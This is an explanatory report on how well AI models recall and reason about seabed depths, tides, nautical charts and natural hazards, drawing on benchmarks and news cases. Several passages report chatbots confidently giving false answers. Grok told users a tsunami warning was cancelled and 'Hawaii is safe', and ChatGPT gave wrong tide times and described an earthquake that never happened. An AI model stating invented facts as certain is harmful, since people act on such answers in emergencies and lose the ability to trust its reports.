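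The same error matters less at other times and places. If the skipper had planned to cross at high water, a two-hour error would have left 1.2 metres less water than expected. On a coast where the tide rises and falls by only 1 metre, the shortfall would never be more than about half a metre.

A mistake over the datum can be worse. The bar is 4.0 metres below mean sea level, which is about 3 metres above the chart's zero here. A chatbot that adds the tide table's 4.2 metres to the 4.0 will report 8.2 metres of water where there are 5.2. All these calculations also assume that the depth is for the right spot, and a bar may be only a few dozen metres across.

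### What a model could recall about the seabed

No published test appears to measure how well text-only models recall charted depths or tide times. The Austrian results aren't encouraging, since GPT-4o's heights there were typically off by hundreds of metres, and people write much less about the seabed than about hills. A model may do well on famous harbours, whose channel depths appear in port guides and news about dredging.

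Language models have no survey to recall for most of the ocean. According to Seabed 2030 (2026), an international project to map the whole ocean floor, 28.7% of it had been mapped by April 2026, or about 104 million square kilometres. Seabed 2030 (2025) reported 27.3% in June 2025. The project added almost five million square kilometres in its latest year, and at that pace the rest would take about 50 more years.

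Even mapped areas may lack detail. In water shallower than 1,500 metres, the project aims for a grid with cells 100 metres wide, which could easily miss a rock. The project's public grid also gives depths for unmapped areas, mostly estimated from satellite measurements of gravity, so a depth in the grid doesn't mean that a ship has measured it.

Surveyors have covered busy coastal waters much better, but what a model has learned about them goes out of date. On November 20, 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) offered all of its electronic charts as a 772-megabyte download, alongside a 28-megabyte file labelled "Ten Days". If that file holds the charts revised in the previous ten days, those charts made up about 4% of the collection by file size. Many of the revisions probably concerned buoys and lights rather than depths.

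A recall test would be easy to run. A tester could take several hundred soundings from A1 areas, ask a model for each depth in metres below the chart's zero, and score well-known channels separately from unnamed seabed.

### Tides are easy to compute and hard to remember

Hydrographers predict the tide at a port by adding up a set of regular waves:

height at time t = Z + Σ A × cos(s × t − g)

Z is the average water level above the chart's zero. Each wave has a size A, a speed s in degrees per hour, and a delay g. The speeds follow from the movements of the Moon and the Sun, so they are the same at every port. The sizes and delays depend on the shape of the coast and the seabed, and hydrographers work them out from a tide gauge's past records of sea height.

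On British coasts, the largest tidal wave generally follows the Moon and peaks every 12.42 hours, and the next largest follows the Sun and peaks every 12 hours. If their amplitudes are 3 metres and 1 metre, the sea rises and falls by 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 metres when they peak together, but by only 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 metres about a week later, when they are out of step.

Standard US tide predictions use 37 waves. Each port needs 75 numbers, which are a size and a delay for each wave plus the average water level. Apart from small corrections, those numbers are enough to predict the port's tides for years ahead. They don't account for weather, and a storm can push the sea well above the prediction.

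A model needs to look up tide times in tables rather than recall them from training. A port has a high or low water about every 6.2 hours, or roughly 1,400 a year, each with its own time and height. The UK Hydrographic Office covers about 700 ports, which makes about a million entries a year. Hardly any of these will appear often in training text, and tables for dates after training may not appear at all. The rows also look alike, so a model that has partly memorized a table could easily give the time for the wrong day.

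High water comes about 50 minutes later each day on average. Yesterday's time is therefore nearly an hour off, and last week's is almost six hours off, close to the actual time of low water. But a time from two weeks ago is only about 40 minutes off, because by then the pattern has almost repeated.

A model could in principle remember the 75 numbers and add the 37 cosines in writing, but the addition is slow and easy to get wrong, and an error of 29 degrees in the delay of the Moon's wave would shift that wave by an hour. The model could run a short program to do the arithmetic, but it would still need the right constants.

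The nearest thing to a test of tide times is a small one by journalists, who asked ChatGPT the Sully Island swimmers' question again. The BBC's *Planning a festive swim?* reports that ChatGPT gave the same wrong time, and was five hours out on another attempt. Low tides are 12.4 hours apart, so a random guess would miss the nearest one by about 3.1 hours on average, and an error of five hours is worse than roughly four in five random guesses. A few attempts aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but a proper test could ask a model about hundreds of ports and dates and compare its average error with 3.1 hours.

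It's also unclear whether ChatGPT was recalling anything. Steven Schockaert, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that the model probably struggles to pick the right value out of a tide table. Reading a row six days too early would produce an error of about five hours, but an invented time could be off by the same amount.

Users can catch some of these errors themselves. According to HM Coastguard's *Coastal safety*, most places on the British coast have two high and two low tides a day, so an answer that puts high and low water two hours apart is almost certainly wrong. But not everyone knows enough to make that check. Bangor University's *Warning to beach goers about the threat of tidal cut off* summarises a survey in which 38% of people in Britain didn't know that there are usually two high tides a day. The check also won't catch a table for the wrong date, because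 its times will be properly spaced.

### Reading depths from a picture of a chart

A chatbot that can't recall a depth may still be able to read one off a chart. An electronic chart stores each buoy, wreck and depth as a separate object that a program can query, but many historical charts exist only as scanned images, and some urgent updates first reach navigators as diagrams. In *ENC-QA*, Pyo, Arndt and colleagues (2026) tested how well models read chart images. They converted 6,612 US electronic charts into images and generated 77,312 questions about them, taking most of the answers from the objects stored in the charts. Because the answers are checked against the charts rather than the sea itself, errors in the original surveys don't affect the scores.

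The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, without tools. The largest had 35 billion parameters, and for most experiments the researchers compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, which may have lowered the scores. They tested no leading closed model and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only to mark answers. The best chatbots of late 2026 could do much better.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Guessing |
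|---|---|---|---|
| Name a symbol shown alone | 0.0% | 0.6% | – |
| Name a symbol on a chart | 2.6% | 7.3% | – |
| Tie a label or depth to its feature | 37.9% | 60.8% | – |
| Say whether marked shapes touch, cross or overlap | 30.8% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
| Compare or measure distances | 34.3% | 71.0% | 25.1% |
| Give directions and bearings | 15.1% | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| List what a path crosses | 46.2% | 69.8% | – |
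| Relate features identified by name | 21.6% | 49.7% | 12.3% |
| Judge whether a ship's direction is allowed | 13.1% | 80.2% | 33.3% |
| Judge whether a ship may enter an area | 42.6% | 79.6% | 48.5% |
| Judge whether a chart change is critical | 43.3% | 62.7% | 50.0% |

The near-zero scores for symbols partly reflect strict marking. If the right answer is "red lateral pillar buoy", a model scores zero for answering "buoy". That seems fair for navigation, because the missing words help a skipper decide which side to pass. Even when Pyo and colleagues accepted the general type of feature as correct, scores reached only 6% to 15% for symbols shown alone and 10% to 25% for symbols on a chart.

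Matching labels to features is the task closest to looking up a depth. The model has to read a number or name and work out which spot or object it belongs to. The two best models each answered 60.8% of questions correctly. That score covers the names of places and buoys as well as depths, so accuracy on depths alone could be higher or lower.

Some of the higher scores in the table are suspicious. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the oldest model in the test, did best at judging whether a ship's direction was allowed, with 80.2%. But its bearings were within 10 degrees only 5.1% of the time, about the same as random guessing. It probably tended to pick whichever answer was common in the direction task.

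Pyo and colleagues also showed models old and new versions of the same chart and asked whether a change was critical to safe navigation. Even with a written list of the old and new values, most models scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

The correct answer isn't always the one common sense suggests. In one sample case, the correct verdict for a depth of 64 metres is "critical", even though the shallowest of the five nearest depths is 47 metres and the largest tankers have a draught of less than 30 metres. The verdicts come from charting rules, or from experts where the rules didn't settle a case. Pairs of experts disagreed on about 6% of the cases they reviewed.

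To find out why models failed, the researchers gave them some of the intermediate facts on a subset of the cases. Accuracy was 57.5% with no extra help, 65.3% when the models were told what the relevant features were, and 63.9% when they were told how the features lay in relation to each other. With both kinds of fact, accuracy reached 81.0%, a gain of 23.5 points, more than the two separate gains combined. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading these facts from the picture, but the models still got about a fifth of the cases wrong when given both kinds.

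A true but irrelevant fact lowered accuracy to 49.7%, no better than chance. This could be a problem for any chatbot that searches before it answers, because a search for one stretch of water will return many true but irrelevant facts.

### The same skills as multiple choice

Chart reading looks easier in an earlier benchmark, *ENC-Bench* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 20,490 questions about 840 US charts. Gemini had the best average, 47.9%, compared with 29.8% for guessing. That average leaves out three of the ten tasks, the ones that require a position, a bearing or a distance.

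Gemini scored 69.5% on symbols shown alone. In that test, models chose from four meanings that included the official wording, while in ENC-QA they had to produce the wording themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models did much worse without options. One with 32 billion parameters scored 50.3% with four options, and one of similar size scored 0.0% in ENC-QA, although the symbols and marking also differed. ENC-QA is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot about a symbol don't normally supply four possible meanings.

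In the ENC-Bench task most relevant to depth, models judge whether a ship with a given draught can safely pass through a marked area. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The open model GLM-4.5V scored highest at 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.6% and GPT-4o scored 45.4%.

The task also leaves out the tide. The expected answer depends on the shallowest charted depth and a safety margin. If a ship has a draught of 25 feet and the shallowest charted depth is 22 feet, the passage is unsafe by the chart alone, but 10 feet of tide would give the ship 7 feet of clearance. "Only near high water" would be better advice for a skipper than "false", but the true/false format doesn't allow that answer.

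Reading positions was harder still. When asked for the coordinates of a marked point, the best model came within 200 pixels only 17.4% of the time, on images that could be about 2,500 pixels wide. In one case, Gemini read the chart's latitude labels as 59 degrees instead of 60, which put its answer about 110 kilometres too far south.

Models seem to be getting better at measuring distances and bearings. The best result in ENC-Bench was 25.9% of distances within a fifth of the true value and 55.6% of bearings within 20 degrees. In ENC-QA, the newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 43.6% of distances within a tenth and 92.2% of bearings within 10 degrees. The benchmarks ask different questions, but ENC-QA's tolerances are half as wide, so the improvement is probably real. The same model named only 0.2% of the symbols shown alone, so better measuring hasn't come with better knowledge of what the symbols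 mean.

### Live water levels

A chatbot needs a tide prediction or a gauge reading to say how high the tide is today, because a picture of a chart doesn't show it. *OceanAI* (Chen, Gajbhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fetches gauge readings and other ocean data from NOAA. When a user asks for Boston's highest water level in 2024, an open model from Meta turns the question into a request with a place and a year. A program sends the request to NOAA's database, and the model writes up the result with the station, the datum and the time.

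OceanAI also records both the location the user asked about and the location the data came from. In a sample record, the two differ by 0.1 degrees in both latitude and longitude, which is about 15 kilometres at that latitude. That distance may hardly matter for sea temperature, but it could matter for the water level inside an estuary.

OceanAI's developers compared it with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 14 prompts. Seven were questions that web pages or reports could answer, such as how fast global sea level rose between 1993 and 2015. All three chatbots got six of those right, and Gemini also got the seventh. The other seven needed figures from NOAA's datasets, and all three chatbots failed every one. OceanAI got all 14 right.

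The Boston question illustrates some of the failures. OceanAI answered 2.79 metres above mean sea level. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.64 feet (2.94 metres), and Grok 3 gave no figure but referred the user to NOAA's website. GPT-4o answered 7.11 feet (2.17 metres). It started from 12 feet above the low-tide datum, then subtracted the height of the average daily highest tide above mean sea level when it should have subtracted the height of mean sea level above the low-tide datum. Those two heights are nearly equal at Boston, so by Gemini's figures the mix-up changed the answer by only about 4 centimetres. Most of the error came from the starting figure of 12 feet, for which Gemini used 14.41.

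OceanAI's own answer may be slightly low. It puts the maximum at exactly 17:00, and in another example it uses hourly readings. If it also used hourly readings here, the sea level could have peaked a few centimetres higher between two of them.

The comparison also favored OceanAI. Its developers chose the prompts, five of the seven data questions involve Boston, and two ask for values from a NOAA dataset that OceanAI can open directly. The scoring treats incomplete answers the same as wrong ones, so Grok's referral to NOAA counted as a failure just like GPT-4o's figure, though the referral was much safer for the user. The results support giving a chatbot access to gauge data, but seven questions about a few places can't show how often ordinary chatbots get water levels wrong.

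OceanAI's datasets cover water levels, sea-level trends and surface temperatures, but not charted depths. A skipper could use OceanAI to check the water level at a nearby gauge but would need a chart for the depth over the bar.

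## How well do models answer questions about floods, fires and other hazards?

Someone who asks a chatbot "Does this street flood?" may want to know how high the water is today, which a gauge can show. A person buying a house there also wants to know how likely it is to flood while they own it, and their mortgage lender wants to know which official flood zone it is in. A correct answer to one of these questions can badly mislead someone who meant another.

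### One address, three questions

| Question | What depends on it | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a flood here in a typical year? | Whether to buy, insure or raise the house | A flood-probability estimate for the site |
| Which official zone is the site in? | Insurance and building rules | The government's current map |
| Is there danger now? | Whether to leave tonight | Warnings, evacuation orders and live gauges |

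One morning in December 2024, the National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning that covered San Francisco Bay. Police in Berkeley ordered people out of the west of the city, according to KALW (2024), while Oakland's own map put fewer than 3% of its residents in a hazard area even in the worst case. An answer to "Am I at risk from a tsunami?" therefore needed to cover both the mapped hazard area and the current warning.

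The wording of a tsunami alert also matters. According to KQED, a watch means people should prepare, an advisory means dangerous waves or currents near the water, and a warning usually means people should move inland or to high ground.

A text-only model has no access to a warning issued this morning, and the official hazard zones in its training data may be out of date. Advice also varies from town to town. Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoRisk-RAG* that Ashland, Oregon, bans planting highly flammable trees and shrubs within 30 feet of a building, while Bend, also in Oregon, has no such rule.

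### A flood map is the output of a model

Nobody can check a chatbot's figure for flood risk, such as a 1% annual chance, by measuring it the way a surveyor can measure the height of a hill.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the official US flood maps. To draw one, engineers estimate the river's flow in a flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. They use a computer model of the channel to calculate the water level along the river at that flow, then compare those levels with the height of the ground. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (Cooper, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) cites research that identifies the flow, the channel and the ground heights as the largest sources of uncertainty.

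River records are usually too short to establish the size of a flood with a 1% annual chance. A 50-year record has only about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing even one flood that large, so engineers often have to extrapolate from smaller floods. A homeowner's experience is even weaker evidence. Thirty dry years hardly distinguish a house with a 1% annual chance of flooding from one with a 2% chance, because the first has a 74% chance of staying dry that long and the second still has a 55% chance.

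If a chatbot's answer matches the flood map, a tester has shown only that the answer is consistent with FEMA's model, and both may be wrong about the river's flood risk.

### Thirty years at 1%

A 1% annual chance sounds small to someone with a 30-year mortgage. If the chance is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰ = 1 − 0.74 ≈ 26%.

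A house hit by a "100-year flood" last year still has a 1% chance of flooding next year. The term is misleading because it suggests that the house is safe for another 99 years.

FEMA's 1% zone also covers a wide range of flood risk, because it includes everywhere with *at least* a 1% chance of flooding each year. In *The FLOod Probability Interpolation Tool (FLOPIT)*, Zarekarizi, Roop-Eckart and colleagues (2020) calculated the annual chance of flooding for each 3-metre cell in about a square kilometre along Sims Bayou in Houston. Inside the 1% zone, the chances ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged about 1 in 30. In the next zone out, which FEMA labels 0.2%, they averaged about 1 in 300.

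| Annual chance | At least one flood in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 10% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 1 in 30 | 64% |
| 10% | 96% |

A house in the 1% flood zone has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, or at least 26% over a 30-year mortgage. A chatbot that finds a Houston address in that zone and reports a 26% chance has done the arithmetic correctly but has given only the minimum. If the house's actual chance is 1 in 30 each year, the right figure is 64%.

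### What the edge of a zone hides

Zarekarizi and colleagues interpolated between the water levels of floods of different sizes to get their finer figures. One of their two methods, which FEMA also uses, assumes that the chance of flooding falls by the same factor with each equal increase in ground height.

Suppose the 10% flood reaches 20.0 metres at some point on a river, the 1% flood reaches 21.0 metres and the 0.2% flood reaches 21.6 metres. Ground at 20.5 metres is halfway between the first two levels, so its annual chance of flooding is √(10% × 1%) ≈ 3.2%. A house at 20.98 metres has an annual chance of about 1.05%, and its neighbour at 21.02 metres has about 0.95%. Over 30 years, their chances are 27% and 25%, which is practically the same risk. But the boundary of the 1% flood zone runs between them, so only the owner of the lower house must buy flood insurance if the mortgage is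 federally backed.

Small errors in height therefore change the estimated flood risk a lot. If a map puts the ground at 20.5 metres but could be off by 20 centimetres, which is typical of a good lidar survey, the annual chance of flooding could be anywhere from 2% to 5%. The heights that text-only models recall are far too rough for this calculation.

Zarekarizi and colleagues quote a warning by Smith in 2000 that people come to see land outside the 1-in-100 zone as "flood-free". A chatbot can easily encourage this belief by telling someone "Your house is not in the high-risk flood zone", which may be true even if the house has a 10% chance of flooding during the mortgage.

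### Public and private estimates for one house

House-hunters in the US can also look up Flood Factor, a score from the First Street Foundation, a non-profit research group. It often indicates a higher risk than FEMA's map does for the same property, partly because it covers more sources of flooding and includes some climate projections. According to Cooper and colleagues, FEMA's maps cover flooding from rivers and storm surges and leave out future changes in climate.

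If a house sits in a dip two kilometres from any river, on a street where the drains overflow in heavy rain, FEMA could correctly put it outside the river's flood zone while Flood Factor correctly gives it a high risk score. For a house behind a levee, the estimates may differ because the modellers had different information about the levee.

FEMA's maps have large gaps too. By 2020 they had cost $10.6 billion but covered only 33% of US rivers and streams, and many were out of date. However, they include detailed local engineering studies, and a national model like First Street's can miss a culvert or wall that determines whether a house floods. Cooper and colleagues don't conclude that either source is more accurate at a given address, and neither provider makes its uncertainty very clear.

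A chatbot asked about insurance rules should give FEMA's flood zone, because lenders have to follow it even where it's wrong. If the question is about risk, the chatbot should give both estimates and say what each leaves out. Averaging them would make little sense if only one includes rain.

### Landslides and avalanches

For other hazards, the reference data for checking answers is even less certain. A landslide susceptibility map ranks slopes by how prone they are to fail, and different methods can rank the same slope differently. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) compares three maps of one area. All three show more danger in the mountainous east than in the flat west. But inside the high-risk areas, one map has patches of "very low" susceptibility where the other two tend to have "moderate".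 A chatbot's answer for such a patch could be marked right or wrong depending on which map the tester chose.

*Which Site, and When* (2026) tests six methods of making such maps in the Himalayas. It scores each by how often it ranks a place where a hazard struck above a comparison place within 50 kilometres where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.50. The methods scored 0.57 to 0.77 for landslides, but for floods from small lakes the best scored 0.54 and the other five scored below 0.50, so disagreement with one of those lake-flood maps is little evidence that a model's answer is wrong.

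Records of past landslides are also imprecise. *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026) matches each recorded slide to a 30-metre cell without modelling the uncertainty in the slide's position, and warns that slides near the border between two classes may have been assigned to the wrong class.

Forecasts of avalanche danger on a particular day are hard to check afterwards, because a slope that was ready to slide but didn't leaves no trace. Logan and Greene (2023) describe how Colorado's avalanche centre checks its own forecasts. An assessor reviews observations from before and after a given day and judges what the danger rating should have been. The method is sensible, but it compares one expert judgement with another.

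### Choosing a suitable method

An agent with tools can calculate a hazard instead of recalling it, but it has to choose a method that suits the question and the data. For example, a program that estimates the volume of a mudflow after a wildfire can't show which streets the mud will reach, so the agent needs a second program for that.

*HazardWeaver* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice on 141 cases, 90 about single hazards and 51 about combinations such as an earthquake that sets off landslides. In 96 of the cases, more than one method was acceptable. An agent scored only if its output was correct, its method suited the case, and all its data came from before a cut-off date. Declining to answer counted as correct only when no suitable method was available.

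The HazardWeaver paper also presents an agent of the same name. The agent uses the scientific literature to list the conditions each method requires, then checks which methods the available data and programs can support. The language model then picks from the methods that pass, and scientific software calculates the result. After each step the agent checks the list again, in case a program has failed or new data have arrived.

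Zhu and colleagues compared it with ten other agent designs, all using the same catalogue of methods and the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

| Cases | HazardWeaver | Best of the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 141 | 89.4% | 41.1% |
| One acceptable method | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Several acceptable methods | 93.8% | 33.3% |

HazardWeaver's score on the cases with several methods fell from 93.8% to 45.8% without the list of conditions, and to 47.9% without the check that one program's output fits the next one's input. Both drops are far too large to be chance. So the model seems to have depended heavily on software to rule out bad methods, and wasn't much good at ruling them out itself.

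The comparison still favours HazardWeaver because the same team wrote the agent and the benchmark, and the benchmark tests methods against the same kind of conditions that the agent checks. The main comparison also reports only the combined score, so it doesn't show how often a rival reached the right output by a method the benchmark rejects.

The paper's scores for the complete agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its language model are inconsistent. The agent scored 35% on 40 cases where the suitable methods could change partway through, so its overall score couldn't have been more than 82% even if it had got every other case right, but the paper reports 86.5%. The 40-case test may have used different settings. Rechecking the methods on those cases raised Llama's score from 15% to 90% but the average of the other four models only from 16% to 29%, so the benefit may depend a great deal on the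 model.

Floods were the clearest weak point for all five models. Some of the benchmark's data comes from other models, including NASA's landslide model, so an answer scored as correct may not match actual conditions on the ground.

### Giving a model the surroundings of a fire

Satellites detect the heat of a wildfire, but heat alone doesn't show whether the fire is near a town or in empty hills. In *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a program that takes the coordinates of the hot spots, draws an outline around each group, and looks up the population, vegetation, weather and nearest fire stations. The program then gives the language model a short summary of this information, with units, and figures from similar days in past fires. The model estimates how many personnel the fire needs that day and how much the day will cost.

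The researchers used 14 large California fires from 2020, nine as past examples and five for testing, with the incident commanders' daily reports as the reference. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Google against two conventional methods, one of them a formula based on the fire's heat and size. These are the average errors for personnel, which are useful only for comparison because the paper's table gives no unit.

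| Fire | Heat-and-size formula | GPT-5 | Best of ten models | Models that beat the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CZU | 3.22 | 2.85 | 2.28 | 3 |
| El Dorado | 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4 |
| LNU | 4.50 | 3.09 | 1.23 | 8 |
| SCU | 1.90 | 1.55 | 1.08 | 6 |
| August Complex | 2.70 | 2.82 | 2.52 | 3 |

The paper's claim that language models outperform the baselines is based on the best of ten models for each fire. The best model varied from fire to fire, and an agency would have to choose one beforehand. Across all models and fires, a language model beat the formula on personnel in 24 of 50 comparisons and on cost in 33 of 50. GPT-5 did better than most, beating the formula on personnel in four of the five fires.

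The evidence that the map data helps comes mainly from graphs and two worked cases. For the SCU fire, GPT-5 without the data recommended two to three times the actual number of personnel, based on the fire's heat and size. With the data, its answer cited the small population nearby and came close to the actual number. For the CZU fire, GPT-5-mini without the data estimated the cost at less than a quarter of the true figure on the worst days. With the data, its estimates reflected the continuous forest and the growing number of people in the fire's path, and rose to near the true cost.

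Both cases make sense, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. The models also date from well after 2020, so they could have learned about these fires from news reports, although that would have helped them both with and without the map data.

*AI4Fire* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested 14 models, none of them among the leading closed ones, with and without grounding. Grounding increased the error for 13 of the 14 models when they allocated firefighting resources. On fire danger, the models' average score for ranking cases was almost the same without grounding (0.440) as with it (0.443). The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks and data, but these results show that extra information about a place doesn't always improve the answer.

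### Tests on real places and real warnings

No published test appears to compare chatbots' answers with official flood zones, landslide maps or avalanche bulletins for a set of named places. The closest studies are about earthquakes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as World Models*, asked nine models how strongly people would feel two Californian earthquakes, Napa in 2014 and Ridgecrest in 2019. For each of 50 points in each of 100 zip codes, they gave the models the earthquake's magnitude and distance, the type of ground, nearby buildings and a street photograph. The models rated the shaking on the 12-grade Mercalli scale, and the study compared their ratings with the average of residents' reports to the U.S. Geological Survey.

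The lowest RMSE by zip code was 0.92 grades for Ridgecrest, from GPT-4.1-mini, and 1.59 for Napa, from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The abstract gives an RMSE of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.88 "at the zip code level", but in the results table both are county figures, from different models and different earthquakes. The 0.88 correlation was GPT-4o's result for Napa, where its RMSE was 2.37 grades. It put the counties roughly in the right order, but its estimates were typically off by more than two grades, which can be the difference between rattling dishes and cracked plaster.

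This test gave the models the local facts, so it doesn't measure whether they can recall them. It covers how hard one known earthquake would shake a place, not the chance of an earthquake there in the next 30 years.

In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride asked ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews about a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu on September 12, 2024. The answers were accurate when the prompt gave the magnitude and date. When the researchers asked only what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", Claude replied that it didn't have enough information, while ChatGPT described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in March 2024 that never happened. The false earthquake apparently came from an AI-generated, news-style web page, so text retrieval had made the answer much worse. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake releases about 1,400 times as much energy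 as a 4.7.

Chatbots have also given wrong answers during emergencies. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe." The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

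Even an official chatbot can lack urgent information. In 2025 the news outlet CalMatters tried one from Cal Fire, California's fire agency. The chatbot couldn't report evacuation orders and gave inconsistent answers about who issues them, according to Route Fifty's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). International Fire and Safety Journal's *California's wildfire chatbot prompts fire protection concerns* reports that the chatbot also gave outdated figures for fire containment.

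Official flood zones would be fairly simple to test properly. A tester could ask for the FEMA zone of a few hundred addresses and count wrong answers separately for houses inside and outside the high-risk area. The long-run chance of flooding is harder to test because there is no agreed true value. One option is to grade how the model got its answer. In Google's *Earth AI* (2025), a response about flooded farms in Minnesota earns full credit for using authoritative flood data and only partial credit for using other data. But a response can use the right data and still misread the zone.

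### False reassurance and needless alarm

A model that never predicts a hazard raises no false alarms, but it also misses every real one. In *AI4Fire*, Amazon's Nova Micro never predicted a fire, while Qwen3 Coder 30B predicted one in 97% of cases. Both ranked the cases by danger poorly, scoring 0.34 and 0.38.

How many false alarms are worth putting up with depends on the costs. Acting on a warning pays when

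chance of the event × loss avoided > cost of acting.

Suppose a night in a motel costs a family $300, and being at home in a flood would cost them the equivalent of $300,000 in injuries and lost belongings. False reassurance that kept them at home in a flood would cost them a thousand times as much as a needless night away, so leaving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood that night is above 0.1%.

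Because dangerous days are rare, even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 days in 1,000 are dangerous, and a chatbot correctly warns a family on 9 of them but also raises the alarm on 5% of the 990 safe days. The family gets 9 real warnings and about 50 false ones. The 50 nights away after false alarms cost them $15,000, while leaving on the 9 dangerous days saves them $2.7 million.

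False alarms do more harm when they lead people to ignore later warnings. If the family grows tired of motels and ignores even one of the nine real alarms, it loses $300,000, twenty times what it would spend on all the needless nights. KQED reports that Berkeley officials had to defend their tsunami evacuations against similar concerns about "crying wolf". False reassurance can also have a lasting effect. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025), a study of wildfire evacuations, points out that people who think their risk is very low may ignore warnings entirely.

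The balance is different for the long-run chance, where the needless cost recurs every year. If a flood would do $100,000 of damage, a 1% annual chance means an average loss of $1,000 a year, and a 0.2% chance means $200. A chatbot that wrongly reports 1% could lead an owner to pay $1,000 a year for insurance worth $200, while wrongly reporting 0.2% could leave the owner with a $100,000 bill. The owner has time to check the figure before buying, but someone in Hawaii who read that the tsunami warning was over had a few hours at most, and the quickest check was the warning centre's website.

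## Do models recognise when they lack knowledge of a place?

A chatbot without access to live tsunami warnings can still answer safely by saying that it can't check them and naming the warning centre. But declining to answer is useful only if the model does it for the right questions. Nobody would use a model that declined every question, even though it would never mislead anyone.

To choose well, a model needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the heights it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

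### Declining the least certain questions

Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions about the heights of mountain passes. It has 90% confidence in 40 of its answers, 60% in 30 and 20% in 30, so it gets 36 + 18 + 6 = 60 right. A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

| Questions the model declines | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
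| None | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Those at 20% confidence | 70% | 54 | 16 | 77% |
| Those at 20% or 60% confidence | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% |

Declining the 20% questions removes 24 wrong answers and loses only 6 right ones. Declining the 60% questions as well removes 12 more wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. Whether that's worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Answering pays when

confidence > harm of a wrong answer / (harm of a wrong answer + benefit of a right one).

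If a wrong height does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50% and the model should answer the 60% questions. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80% and the model should decline them.

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help it choose which answers to withhold. This would happen if it gave 60% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 of them were right. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

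### How often leading models guess

A test that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, made this argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for refusals. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

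The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully right one. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra it was 55% and 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model on the AA-Omniscience v1.1 page. But its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable would do better in a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, but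 Carbon would be safer for someone acting on the answer.

The tendency to guess also changes from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear whether the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra means guessing has increased again, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions between the two tests.

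AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, so it is not a geographic test. A model that declines to answer obscure legal questions may well be more cautious about the depth of a bay too, but nobody seems to have checked. Some geographic tests don't allow refusals. In the land-or-water maps, for example, models had to choose one of two words.

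A geographic version could include questions about surveyed heights and depths and some about invented passes and reefs, where the only correct response is to decline. GeoBenchX, a benchmark for models with map tools, includes unsolvable tasks for a similar reason.

### Confidence on local questions

Models can judge their own answers quite well on some subjects. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of the answers that models rated as least uncertain were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as the stated uncertainty rose. But much more has been written about exam subjects than about most places, so this result may not hold for local facts.

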